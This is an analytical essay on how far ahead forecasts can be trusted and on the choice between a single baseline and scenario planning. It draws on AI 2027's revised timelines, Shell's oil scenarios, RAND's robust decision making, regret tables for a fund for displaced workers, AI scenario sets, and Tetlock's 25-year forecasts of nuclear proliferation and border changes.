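A single pace figure makes it easy to correct the story's dates. The story's 2027 runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then moved them later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected spending on computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

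Later in 2026 the forecasters raised their estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. They had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the coding scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the increase. They thought the early 2026 chapter on automated coding had held up very well. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, because the Chinese government had not pooled its companies' AI projects as it does in the story.

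METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. METR would not have been surprised by any rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. If AI's share is 80 percent on a ratio scale, AI alone multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and METR's range implies anything from 1.2 to 2.4. This is one uncertain estimate for one company, and it doesn't show that the whole story is five months ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, found that many who responded to the new evidence were sceptical.

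### A story that was too slow

In December 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn posted *The next decades might be wild*, inspired by Kokotajlo's story. He assumed that transformative AI would become affordable around 2036 and described the world before and after that, in steps of about a decade, larger than Kokotajlo's. In his scenario, AI more than doubles a programmer's output by the end of the 2020s.

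Kokotajlo asked in a comment why this had not sped up AI research too, and why superintelligence took another ten to twenty years after AI had automated most AI research. A list of developments for 2040 would probably not have prompted either question, because both concern how one period affects the next.

In early April 2023, less than four months after posting, Hobbhahn added a note saying his dates were too late. He now expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030. He still found the underlying trends plausible, so he mainly changed the pace of the story.

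Most other forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only ones to overestimate it, and then by a little. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, which extended existing trends, were also too slow. Extending trends therefore erred on the slow side over that period, though planners often treat it as a safe middle course.

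### What 90 percent a year adds up to

The main objection to year-by-year stories is that a long chain of guesses will almost certainly break somewhere. If each year's events are 90 percent likely given everything before them, the probability that five years all go as written is

0.9^5 = 0.59.

If each year of a scenario has a 90 percent chance of being right given that the earlier years were, the chance of getting all nineteen years from 2021 to 2040 right is 0.9^19, or about 14 percent. This calculation doesn't assume that the years are independent. To have even odds of getting all nineteen right, an author would have to be about 96 percent sure of each year.

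Real stories are much less likely to come true in full, because they make many claims about each year. Kokotajlo got about 54 percent of the graded predictions right. If 35 independent predictions each had a 54 percent chance of being right, the chance of all of them being right would be about one in two billion. He told Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he saw such stories as an addition to ordinary forecasting.

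A baseline also becomes less probable with each claim it includes, as with the thirteen trends behind Kahn and Wiener's Standard World. Jumping straight to 2040 doesn't help, because adding claims lowers the probability however many years lie between them.

The 59 percent is also the chance of one particular path, and the world may reach the same destination by another. Say that the five steps lead to useful AI assistants, and that if any step fails there is still a 50 percent chance of getting them some other way. The probability of useful assistants is then

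0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.80.

The Diplomacy prediction worked out like this. A planner who cares about the assistants loses little if the route is wrong.

Kokotajlo's main reply is that writing the steps down tests whether they fit together. A possibility that seemed absurd may turn out to need only steps that each make sense, or the author may find gaps she can't fill. The *AI 2027* team found such a gap when it tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months. Lifland told Filan that they could not find believable political events that would give the developers that much time. Writing can also raise new questions. Kokotajlo began to wonder how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings only when his scenario reached 2026 and had millions of people asking them.

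The reply is convincing, but a consistent story can still be very unlikely. Readers may forget this because a detailed story feels more real than an abstract argument. Lifland considers that sense of realism an advantage for reaching a wide audience, but it makes probabilities harder to judge. The team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more certain than they were.

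An author who picks the likeliest event at every step will write a story that is too calm, even if she judges every step correctly. Lifland gave the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The author would never include such an event, but over five years the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^60, or 84 percent, and the expected number is 1.8. The team tried to allow for this. Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events, although critics could then have objected to each one. Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection had the same bias by design.

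### Errors in a chain and in a jump

An error early in a chain can fade, persist or grow. As a simple model, let the error in each year be *a* times the error in the year before. If an author starts with an error of 5 percent, then after five years it is

0.05 × *a*^5.

With *a* = 0.5 the error has almost disappeared, at 0.16 percent, but it is still 5 percent with *a* = 1 and 38 percent with *a* = 1.5. The Diplomacy error faded because developers found another way to build agents, while the propaganda error grew because each year's politics built on the previous year's. *AI 2027* centres on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and this would make *a* larger than 1. An author who slightly overestimates AI in 2026 will therefore predict everything that follows much too early.

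Someone who jumps to 2040 with a single growth rate avoids this kind of magnification, but any error in the rate applies to every year. If she sets growth one percentage point too high, her forecast of the economy's size is about 21 percent too high after 19 years. If a year-by-year author's growth figures are each off by a point in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the forecast is typically off by only about 4 percent. But authors often make the same mistake repeatedly, as Kokotajlo did about the time it takes to build chip factories, and then writing year by year loses this advantage.

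An author who writes the future year by year can see sooner where her forecast is wrong. After twelve months she can compare her scenario with events and adjust the rest, as the AI Futures Project did. A planner who describes only 2040 has to wait, unless she also writes down what she expects in between, as the Congressional Budget Office does for the federal budget.

The years in between can also matter more than the final date. Suppose Congress pays $100 billion a year into the fund for displaced workers from 2027 to 2040, and workers claim $1.2 trillion over that period. Ignoring interest, the fund has $200 billion left at the end of 2040 regardless of when the claims are made, so an official who looked only at that year would not see an earlier shortfall. If workers claim $200 billion a year from 2035 to 2040, the fund never runs short. If they claim $300 billion a year from 2029 to 2032,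 it is empty at the end of 2029 and $600 billion in debt three years later.

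## The case for planning without a single baseline

An official who plans for one expected future has to decide whether displaced workers will start claiming benefits in 2029 or 2035, even if she has no good grounds for choosing. Critics of the single baseline think she should test the fund that pays them against both dates and many other futures, and look for a design that works in most of them.

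Their main complaint is that a single expected future anchors people too closely to the first picture they had in mind. In 2005 a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the centre's leadership wrote three futures that allowed for commercial and foreign spacecraft. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, recount how the leaders rejected all three. Many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and assumed that their centre would stay dominant. In 2020 SpaceX, a private company, carried NASA astronauts into orbit. This is one case, and it offers evidence for both sides. The leaders clung to a single future, but reading three alternatives did not change their minds at the time, although the centre later adopted some of the team's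 ideas.

Critics also complain that forecasts tend to fail when people most need them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) uses this example to argue that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right, so managers learn to trust them in calm years and still rely on them when a crisis comes.

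### How Shell planned for an oil shock

Pierre Wack ran the unit that studied the business environment at the oil company Shell from 1971 to 1981. Shell's older planning system looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Wack first tried scenarios at the French subsidiary, where he combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether the French government would keep or relax its restrictive oil policy. The four resulting scenarios led to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. Four scenarios for the whole company had the same defect in 1971, and its top managers could not see what to do with them.

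Wack's team then looked for what he calls "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. He compares them to heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

The planners studied each oil-exporting country's interests. They expected Iran's reserves to start shrinking after about five years, which would give Iran a reason to raise prices instead of pumping more. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but its government could not usefully spend the extra revenue. No large exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue. Imports into the United States, Europe and Japan were growing faster every year. The planners concluded that producers would hold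 back supply and that prices would rise sharply. They did not know when this would happen, how far prices would go or how governments would respond.

They built contrasting scenarios around those open questions. In one family, presented in 1972, oil supply broke down around 1975 and governments, depending on the scenario, left the problem to markets, intervened heavily or found no solution. A second family showed what would have to happen for business to carry on as usual. The planners nicknamed one of these scenarios "three miracles" because it needed huge oil finds everywhere, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. It showed managers who had assumed steady growth how much luck that growth required. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of large enough finds at 30 percent in each oil province. If three provinces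 all had to succeed and their chances were independent, the overall chance would be 0.3³, or about 2.7 percent.

By 1973 the planners considered the disruption inevitable. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, one in which it came 5 years late, roughly the time needed to bring a new plant into service, and one in which it came 15 years late, roughly the time needed to pay the plant off. These let managers estimate how much they would regret preparing too early. The oil embargo came in October 1973, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios.

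Wack's account is impressive, but he was describing his own method and does not compare Shell with oil companies that planned in other ways. He also admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), planning of this kind was never really about predicting the future. If so, the right test is whether it changes managers' decisions, and strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios struggle to base decisions on them.

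### What the scenarios share

The main scenarios of 1973 differed in how governments responded, but all of them contained the same tight oil market. Wack's team made the disruption its surprise-free scenario, in Kahn's sense. Wack's determined elements therefore amount to a partial baseline, because they fix some features of the future for every scenario and leave the rest open.

Wack treats something as fixed only if events that have already happened guarantee it, which is a stricter test than most baselines use. The official could include the number of people over 20 in 2046, but not the price of computing, because a twenty-year trend doesn't guarantee that engineers will keep lowering it. Most of Kokotajlo's list for 2040 would fail the test too.

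Wack and a defender of baselines both want some common background, but they differ over how much evidence a claim needs before it belongs there. Wack concedes that there are seldom enough determined elements to support a single forecast. Planners can also misjudge what is determined. By 1973 a tight oil market was already determined, but the war that set off the embargo was not, and a manager who treated 1975 as a firm date would have prepared too late.

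Planners who write several AI scenarios also keep baselines for comparison. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* covers scenarios from modest to extreme change and compares each with a path without AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than on that path by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower.

### Robust decision making

At RAND, the American research organisation where Kahn had worked, analysts replaced the handful of stories with thousands of computer runs. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, argue that any small number of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong, but that a very varied collection may include one that is close enough. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate by electric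 transmission, and another thought three hours would count as a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could tell which commentators to believe, but planners would not have needed to know if their plan worked under all 74 descriptions.

Analysts begin by listing the actions the planner can take, the uncertainties she can't control, the relationships that turn both into outcomes, and the measures people would use to judge those outcomes. For the fund, the actions might be five contribution rates. The uncertainties might be when AI displaces workers, how many it displaces, how long they stay unemployed and how fast the economy grows. Ten values for each of the four uncertainties make 10,000 futures, and testing all five rates in each takes 50,000 runs.

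The computer then calculates each plan's regret in each future, meaning how far the plan falls short of the one that would have done best there:

regret of plan *j* in future *f* = (best result of any plan in *f*) − (result of *j* in *f*).

Next, the analysts search for futures in which a promising plan has high regret and identify what those futures have in common. They might find that the fund fails mainly when claims start before 2031 and growth stays below 2 percent. They revise the plan, perhaps by raising contributions automatically once unemployment among office workers passes a set level, and test it again. After several rounds, they report the futures in which it still fails.

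Shell's planners wrote scenarios and then tested strategies against them. In Lempert (2019), *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, analysts work in the reverse order. They first stress-test strategies over a great many paths, then use the results to identify the scenarios that matter for policy. The official would end up with a scenario with early claims and slow growth because her plan fails under those conditions, whether or not anyone found that story interesting beforehand.

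Lempert and colleagues tried the method on a century of global economic growth and environmental damage. No fixed strategy was robust, whether it continued existing policy or began a crash effort. A more successful strategy set environmental targets for the first ten years, adjusted policy every year to meet them, and eased off if the costs rose too high. It did well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and on four measures of human welfare. The analysis was a demonstration, too coarse to guide real policy, but it gives some support to plans that can change as people learn more.

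### A regret table for the fund

Suppose the official has two plans. Under plan A, the government repays debt and sets up no fund. Under plan B, it starts a large fund now. The table gives each plan's payoff, in arbitrary units, if the world follows the baseline and if AI displaces many workers quickly.

| | Payoff, baseline world | Payoff, fast-AI world | Regret, baseline world | Regret, fast-AI world | Worst regret |
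|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the baseline world the best payoff is 10, so plan B has a regret of 2. In the fast-AI world the best payoff is 6, so plan A has a regret of 6. An official who wants to minimize her worst regret chooses B.

She could instead compare expected payoffs. If the baseline world has probability *p*, plan A has the higher expected payoff when

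10*p* > 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 0.75. She should choose A only if she thinks the baseline world more than 75 percent likely. If the baseline world has a 60 percent chance, it is the most likely future and still the wrong one to plan for alone, since plan A would pay 6 on average and plan B 7.2.

As a third plan, the official could start a small fund and write into law that contributions rise when displacement does. If this plan has a payoff of 9 in the baseline world and 5 in the fast-AI world, its regret is 1 in each. Plan A then has a higher expected payoff than the small fund only if the baseline world is more than 83 percent likely. The small fund gives up a little in both worlds so that larger contributions can wait until displacement rises. It loses much of that advantage if Congress takes years to respond to the trigger, or if many workers lose their jobs before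 the larger contributions build up.

### Scenario sets for AI

Several organisations now publish sets of possible futures for AI, such as the OECD's AI trajectories to 2030. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives the most explicit account of how to build such a set. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept the nine they considered most independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers.

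The researchers then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it. Each has its own stated assumptions and two endings. In "The Plateau", progress slows as developers run out of good training data, and in 2027 the leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people adapt comfortably to cheap and useful AI. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download,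 and hackers remove its safeguards within weeks. A government that had prepared only for slow progress would be ready for the first ending but badly unprepared for the second.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, takes a similar approach but groups its five scenarios by AI capability. Progress slows in two, continues in two and takes off in one. For the office's first set, in 2023, more than 70 experts helped it combine the extremes of five uncertainties. Analysts cut the 32 resulting combinations to 13, and experts voted to keep five. The newer set has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, so its five scenarios represent 15,625 possible combinations. The scenarios leave out British government action so that officials can add a policy and see how it performs in each. The office hopes departments will use the set as a "shared baseline", meaning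 that they would all plan with the same five futures rather than a single one.

The choice of factors matters as much as the number of scenarios. The think tank dropped job losses from its nine factors because it thought they depended largely on how independently AI systems can work. The British office instead made job losses a separate uncertainty in 2026, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. An official designing a fund for displaced workers needs the British approach, because the think tank's factors would not let her vary the number of claimants separately from AI's capabilities.

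Scenario sets also age quickly. In "The Plateau", money for large data centres starts to run out before the end of 2026. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was reporting that capital spending by the largest technology firms had more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and citing METR's estimate that leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. It still kept two slow scenarios. That is defensible for a set meant to test policies, but a scenario's place in the set is not evidence that it is still likely.

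### Forecasts that fix the pace of AI

Neither set gives probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* adds them by asking for conditional forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated how likely each was to be the closest match to reality. They forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on their own views of AI and then assuming that a given scenario had come true.

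In the slow scenario, AI can do half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can complete coding tasks that take five days and help to run laboratories. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms all freelance software engineers and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can work in any home or factory. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, close to the AI experts' 38 percent and below the forecasters' 45 percent. The table also shows the economists' median forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, as reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

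| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' probability | Labour force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives 57.6 percent, close to the 58 percent that respondents forecast without conditions. Medians need not average out this way, but the match suggests the answers were consistent. A reader who disagrees about the pace of AI progress can keep the economists' conditional forecasts and change the weights. The forecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor gave slow progress a 3 percent chance, moderate 48 percent and rapid 49 percent. With those weights, the average falls only to 56.1 percent.

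It moves so little because the three medians are close together. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts lies between the scenarios. Most of the uncertainty would remain even if everyone knew how capable AI would be in 2030. Within the rapid scenario alone, the economists' 80 percent range for participation in 2050 runs from 45.5 to 61 percent. The institute counts one percentage point in 2030 as 2.76 million people. At that population, the range covers about 43 million people, while the slow and rapid medians differ by fewer than 12 million. To size her fund, the official has to vary how employers and workers respond within each AI scenario, not just decide which scenario she believes.

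The growth forecasts are similarly cautious. The median respondent in every group expected 2.5 percent a year, above the 1.7 to 2.0 percent that *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives for typical official and private baselines. For the rapid scenario, economists expected 3.5 percent in 2050, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. They cited shortages of power and chips, and the decades that factories took to benefit from electricity. They may be right, but they were judging a world nobody has seen. Some of their odds on AI may also be out of date. METR's 12-hour estimate for coding already comes close to the slow scenario for 2030, although its test tasks differ from freelance jobs.

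### Whether planners can do without probabilities

Critics object that planners can't rank precautions without probabilities. A government could prepare for fast AI, a pandemic or a war, but its budget is limited, and each precaution looks wise if the event it guards against happens. In the regret table, the better plan depends on the probability of fast AI. If the rapid scenario stands for the fast-AI world, the economists' 14 percent gives plan A an expected payoff of 8.6 and plan B 7.7, so the official should not build the large fund. With Bayesian Investor's 49 percent, plan A gets 5.1 and plan B gets 7.0, so she should build it.

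The best reply is to calculate the threshold first and argue about probabilities afterwards. Officials who put the probability of fast AI at 30, 50 and 70 percent can all agree on plan B over plan A, because each estimate is above the 25 percent threshold. They need to resolve their disagreement only if some of their estimates fall below it. Lempert and colleagues recommend something similar, asking how far the assumed probabilities would have to shift to change the conclusion. This requires much less than a full forecast, but the choice still depends on probabilities.

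Leaving out probabilities entirely doesn't make the choice neutral. Suppose someone adds a third world, in which the AI industry collapses and the economy with it, and there plan A has a payoff of 12 and plan B 4. Plan B's worst regret rises to 8, while plan A's stays at 6, so the rule of minimising the worst regret now favours A, even if the collapse has a probability of only 1 percent. With 60 percent on the baseline world and 39 percent on fast AI, plan B still has the higher expected payoff, at 7.2 against 6.1. The statistician Leonard Savage, who analysed the rule, knew that it could give too much weight to unlikely disasters and that people in a group could manipulate it. RAND's method guards against this by considering regret over many futures instead of only the worst.

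A handful of scenarios can mislead just as a single one can. A reader who gives each of the five British scenarios an equal chance puts 20 percent on the take-off. If the office had written a second take-off scenario, the same reader would put 33 percent on it, with no new evidence about AI. Authors can also choose scenarios for convenience. In a study of 24 large Australian companies that Chermack and colleagues summarise, the climate scenarios varied so much in their assumptions that companies could pick flattering ones. The Centre for Future Generations says it left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because such futures were unlikely. Counting its scenarios would therefore exaggerate the danger from such models.

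Running thousands of futures avoids some of this, since nobody has to choose five. But the futures all come from models that people wrote. If the official's model lets AI replace office clerks but never electricians, she will learn nothing about unemployed electricians by running it 10,000 times. Lempert and colleagues consider missing futures a greater threat to their method than implausible ones, and advise analysts to include doubtful cases. They also asked a group of colleagues to invent surprises, added these to the model and tested their plan again. This helps only with surprises that someone in the group can imagine.

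## How fast forecasts lose accuracy with distance

A planner has to decide how far ahead to trust a trend, whether she fixes one baseline or tests a plan against thousands of futures. A common answer is "a decade or two", and simple arithmetic shows the assumptions that answer requires.

Suppose the official projects the size of the economy from its average growth rate. Recessions and booms will push the economy off her path, and she may also have assumed the wrong growth rate. Let the typical shock in any one year be 2 percent, independent of the shocks in other years. Some shocks cancel others, so after *h* years they add up to about 2√*h* percent rather than 2*h* percent. An error in the growth rate never cancels. If it is typically 0.5 percentage points, it puts the projection out by about 0.5*h* percent after *h* years. When the two errors are independent, they combine to

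√((2√*h*)² + (0.5*h*)²) = √(4*h* + 0.25*h*²).

| Horizon | Error from yearly shocks | Error from the growth rate | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.3% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 16 years | 8.0% | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| 25 years | 10.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| 50 years | 14.1% | 25.0% | 28.7% |

The growth-rate error overtakes the shocks at 16 years, where 2√*h* equals 0.5*h*. These inputs are illustrative, and the crossing point is very sensitive to them. It would move to 64 years if the growth-rate error were 0.25 points instead of 0.5, and to four years if yearly shocks were 1 percent instead of 2.

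The combined error grows fastest in the first few years, then more slowly, with no jump at the crossing point. It rises by a little over half a percentage point a year at both 16 and 40 years. The crossing point changes only what would improve the forecast. In the first decade, most of the error comes from shocks that nobody could foresee, whereas over 25 years the official would gain more from a better estimate of long-run growth.

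The same errors make her forecast of the economy's size less accurate with distance, but her forecast of average growth more accurate. Dividing the combined error by the number of years gives an error in average growth of 0.8 points a year over 10 years, 0.64 over 25 and 0.57 over 50. Claims about how fast accuracy falls therefore mean little unless the forecaster specifies which quantity is being forecast.

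### What older forecasts can show

Replacing these inputs with measured ones would require many old long-range forecasts and a record of how they turned out. Muehlhauser looked for such records in 2019 and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them, partly because probabilities were missing and there was no baseline method.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Forecasters in 1964 expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that only plays excellent chess counts as one. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers who tried to score it found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to estimate it from the surrounding years.

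The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known long-range projects had apparently never checked their forecasts. Few projects had several people or methods answer the same questions, so a good result could reflect a good method, a good forecaster or an easy question. A planner may also learn little about her own problem from even a well-designed study. Researchers usually write test questions that have clear answers and plenty of precedents, but the question of how many workers AI will displace has neither.

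Some of the forecasts that Muehlhauser quotes as examples of precision were fairly accurate. One from 1980 put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 4 percent too high after twenty years. But population changes slowly, and a few examples chosen for their clear wording can't show how accurate long-range forecasts usually are.

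Fye et al. compared nine attributes of past technology forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. A planner who describes the world at a fixed date needs to know when things will happen, so she should not rely on experts alone. She also has no general reason to shift all the experts' dates earlier or later.

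Muehlhauser paid the same researchers for a follow-up on long-range forecasts only. According to Muehlhauser, they aimed to score at least 400 forecasts, but the results were again hard to learn from. He thought the other reviews he had found shared many of the same weaknesses, including Kott and Perconti's from 2018 and Albright's review of *The Year 2000*, which found that fewer than half the predicted innovations had arrived on time. These studies support the view that accuracy falls with distance, but they are a poor basis for estimating how fast.

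People sometimes claim that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser traced this claim to a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had collected thousands of forecasts from specialists in politics and economics. When the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due, and its "long-term" results mostly covered horizons of three to five years. Accuracy fell toward chance at those horizons, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people repeated the claim. There were too few longer-range results to show whether accuracy kept falling after five years or levelled off.

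### Forecasts of bombs and borders

Most of Tetlock's 25-year questions had come due by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored some of them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change, through secession or through war or negotiation with a neighbour. For each question they gave a probability that the change would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years.

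Tetlock and his co-authors chose these subjects because they change slowly. They wanted questions on which change was uncommon but had known causes, so they used only subjects where between 5 and 25 percent of cases changed over 25 years. A question nobody in 1997 could have answered, such as who would be the American president in 2022, would have made long-range forecasting look hopeless, while an easy one, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb, would have made everyone look skilled. They compare the task to that of an engineer who can't say when a house on a hillside will slide, but can estimate how fast the risk rises if she knows the slope and the soil.

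The main measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a change and 0 for no change. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a change a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The table compares the forecasters with two baseline methods. The "no change" method always forecasts zero, and the base-rate method always forecasts the share of cases that did change, which nobody could have known in advance.

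| Subject and horizon | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

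Forecast error grew with distance, and Tetlock and colleagues calculate that it grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of the rise has nothing to do with the forecasters, because few countries change in five years and almost anyone who gives low probabilities over that period scores well. The baseline methods also get worse with distance, so the gap between them and the forecasters is more informative. On borders, the forecasters' error was more than a third below the base-rate method's at ten years but only about an eighth below it at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was about two-thirds below the base-rate method's at ten years and still half below it at 25.

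*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, added a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). It shows how well forecasters rank cases, regardless of how high or low their probabilities are overall. Each country that changed is paired with each country that did not, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the country that changed had received the higher probability, with ties counting half. If two countries that built bombs had forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3, and three that did not had 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the ranking is right in five of the six pairs and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

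Experts on nuclear weapons had an AUC of 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the AUC for non-experts fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both specialists and generalists. A government that acted whenever the experts put the five-year risk at 30 percent or more would have caught 82 percent of the cases of proliferation and raised false alarms in 4 percent of the other cases. The AUC can make long-range forecasts look better than they are, because it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are the right size. Dividing every probability by ten, for example, would leave the AUC unchanged but badly understate the risks.

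The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that bombs and borders differ in how regular their causes are. A government needs the technical means to build a bomb and a strong reason to want one, and specialists can check both. Borders move for reasons that vary from dispute to dispute. Expertise should help most where the causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everybody. Treisman added that a longer time horizon can even make forecasting easier. In his work, the effect of economic development on democracy is more predictable over the long run than over a few years.

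### How risk adds up

A forecaster who gives a probability for five years has already committed herself to something about 25. If the chance of an event in each period is *f*, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent each year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4 percent. Adding the yearly chances would give 100 percent, which is too high, and averaging them would give 1 percent, which is far too low.

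Tetlock and colleagues used this rule to check whether people's forecasts for different horizons were consistent. They calculated the 10- and 25-year forecasts implied by each five-year forecast and compared these with the forecasts people actually gave. The average difference was 0.08, compared with 0.10 for simple addition. However, most people who gave a five-year chance of 10 percent or more raised it too little for the longer horizons. The experts on nuclear weapons came closest to the rule.

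Planners can easily underestimate how much the chance of a baseline being overturned grows over longer periods. If a planner sees a 10 percent chance that something will overturn it within five years, and the risk stays the same in each five-year period, she should expect a 19 percent chance within ten years and 41 percent within 25. If she says 20 percent for 25 years, her estimate is about half what it should be. The risk may also rise if a technology that improves every year becomes more likely to overturn the trend, and then even 41 percent is too low.

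### How much the 25-year result can bear

Tetlock and his co-authors acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The long-range questions were a side project that hardly anyone expected to reveal any skill, and few people answered them. In 1988 there were only four proliferation experts, classified as such because they answered yes to a question about their careers. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Their probability scale ran in steps of 0.1, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 percent had to write zero, and 65 percent of all answers were zeros. The questions favoured forecasters by design, and they covered a fairly calm period of history, which provides only one sample of how events could have gone.

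The study also has too few events to support a general rate at which expert accuracy declines. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the last two count twice because both groups judged them. The experts gave these three countries an average 25-year chance of a little over 70 percent, against a little over 50 from the non-experts. The experts' largest error was giving Iran a 52 percent chance. They plainly knew something, since they also gave lower chances than the non-experts to most countries that stayed without the bomb.

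Another limit is that people who discount upheaval score better in calm periods, whether they understand the risk or have been lucky. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13 percent. No one did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Surprise-free baselines get the same benefit in calm periods.

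### Economic series over 10, 25 and 50 years

Economic statistics go back further and cover far more cases. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) tested six simple models on ten variables, including growth, inflation and interest rates. The September 2024 version, which has the detailed results, covers 136 series, with up to 18 countries per variable. Most of the series run from the 1870s to 2020.

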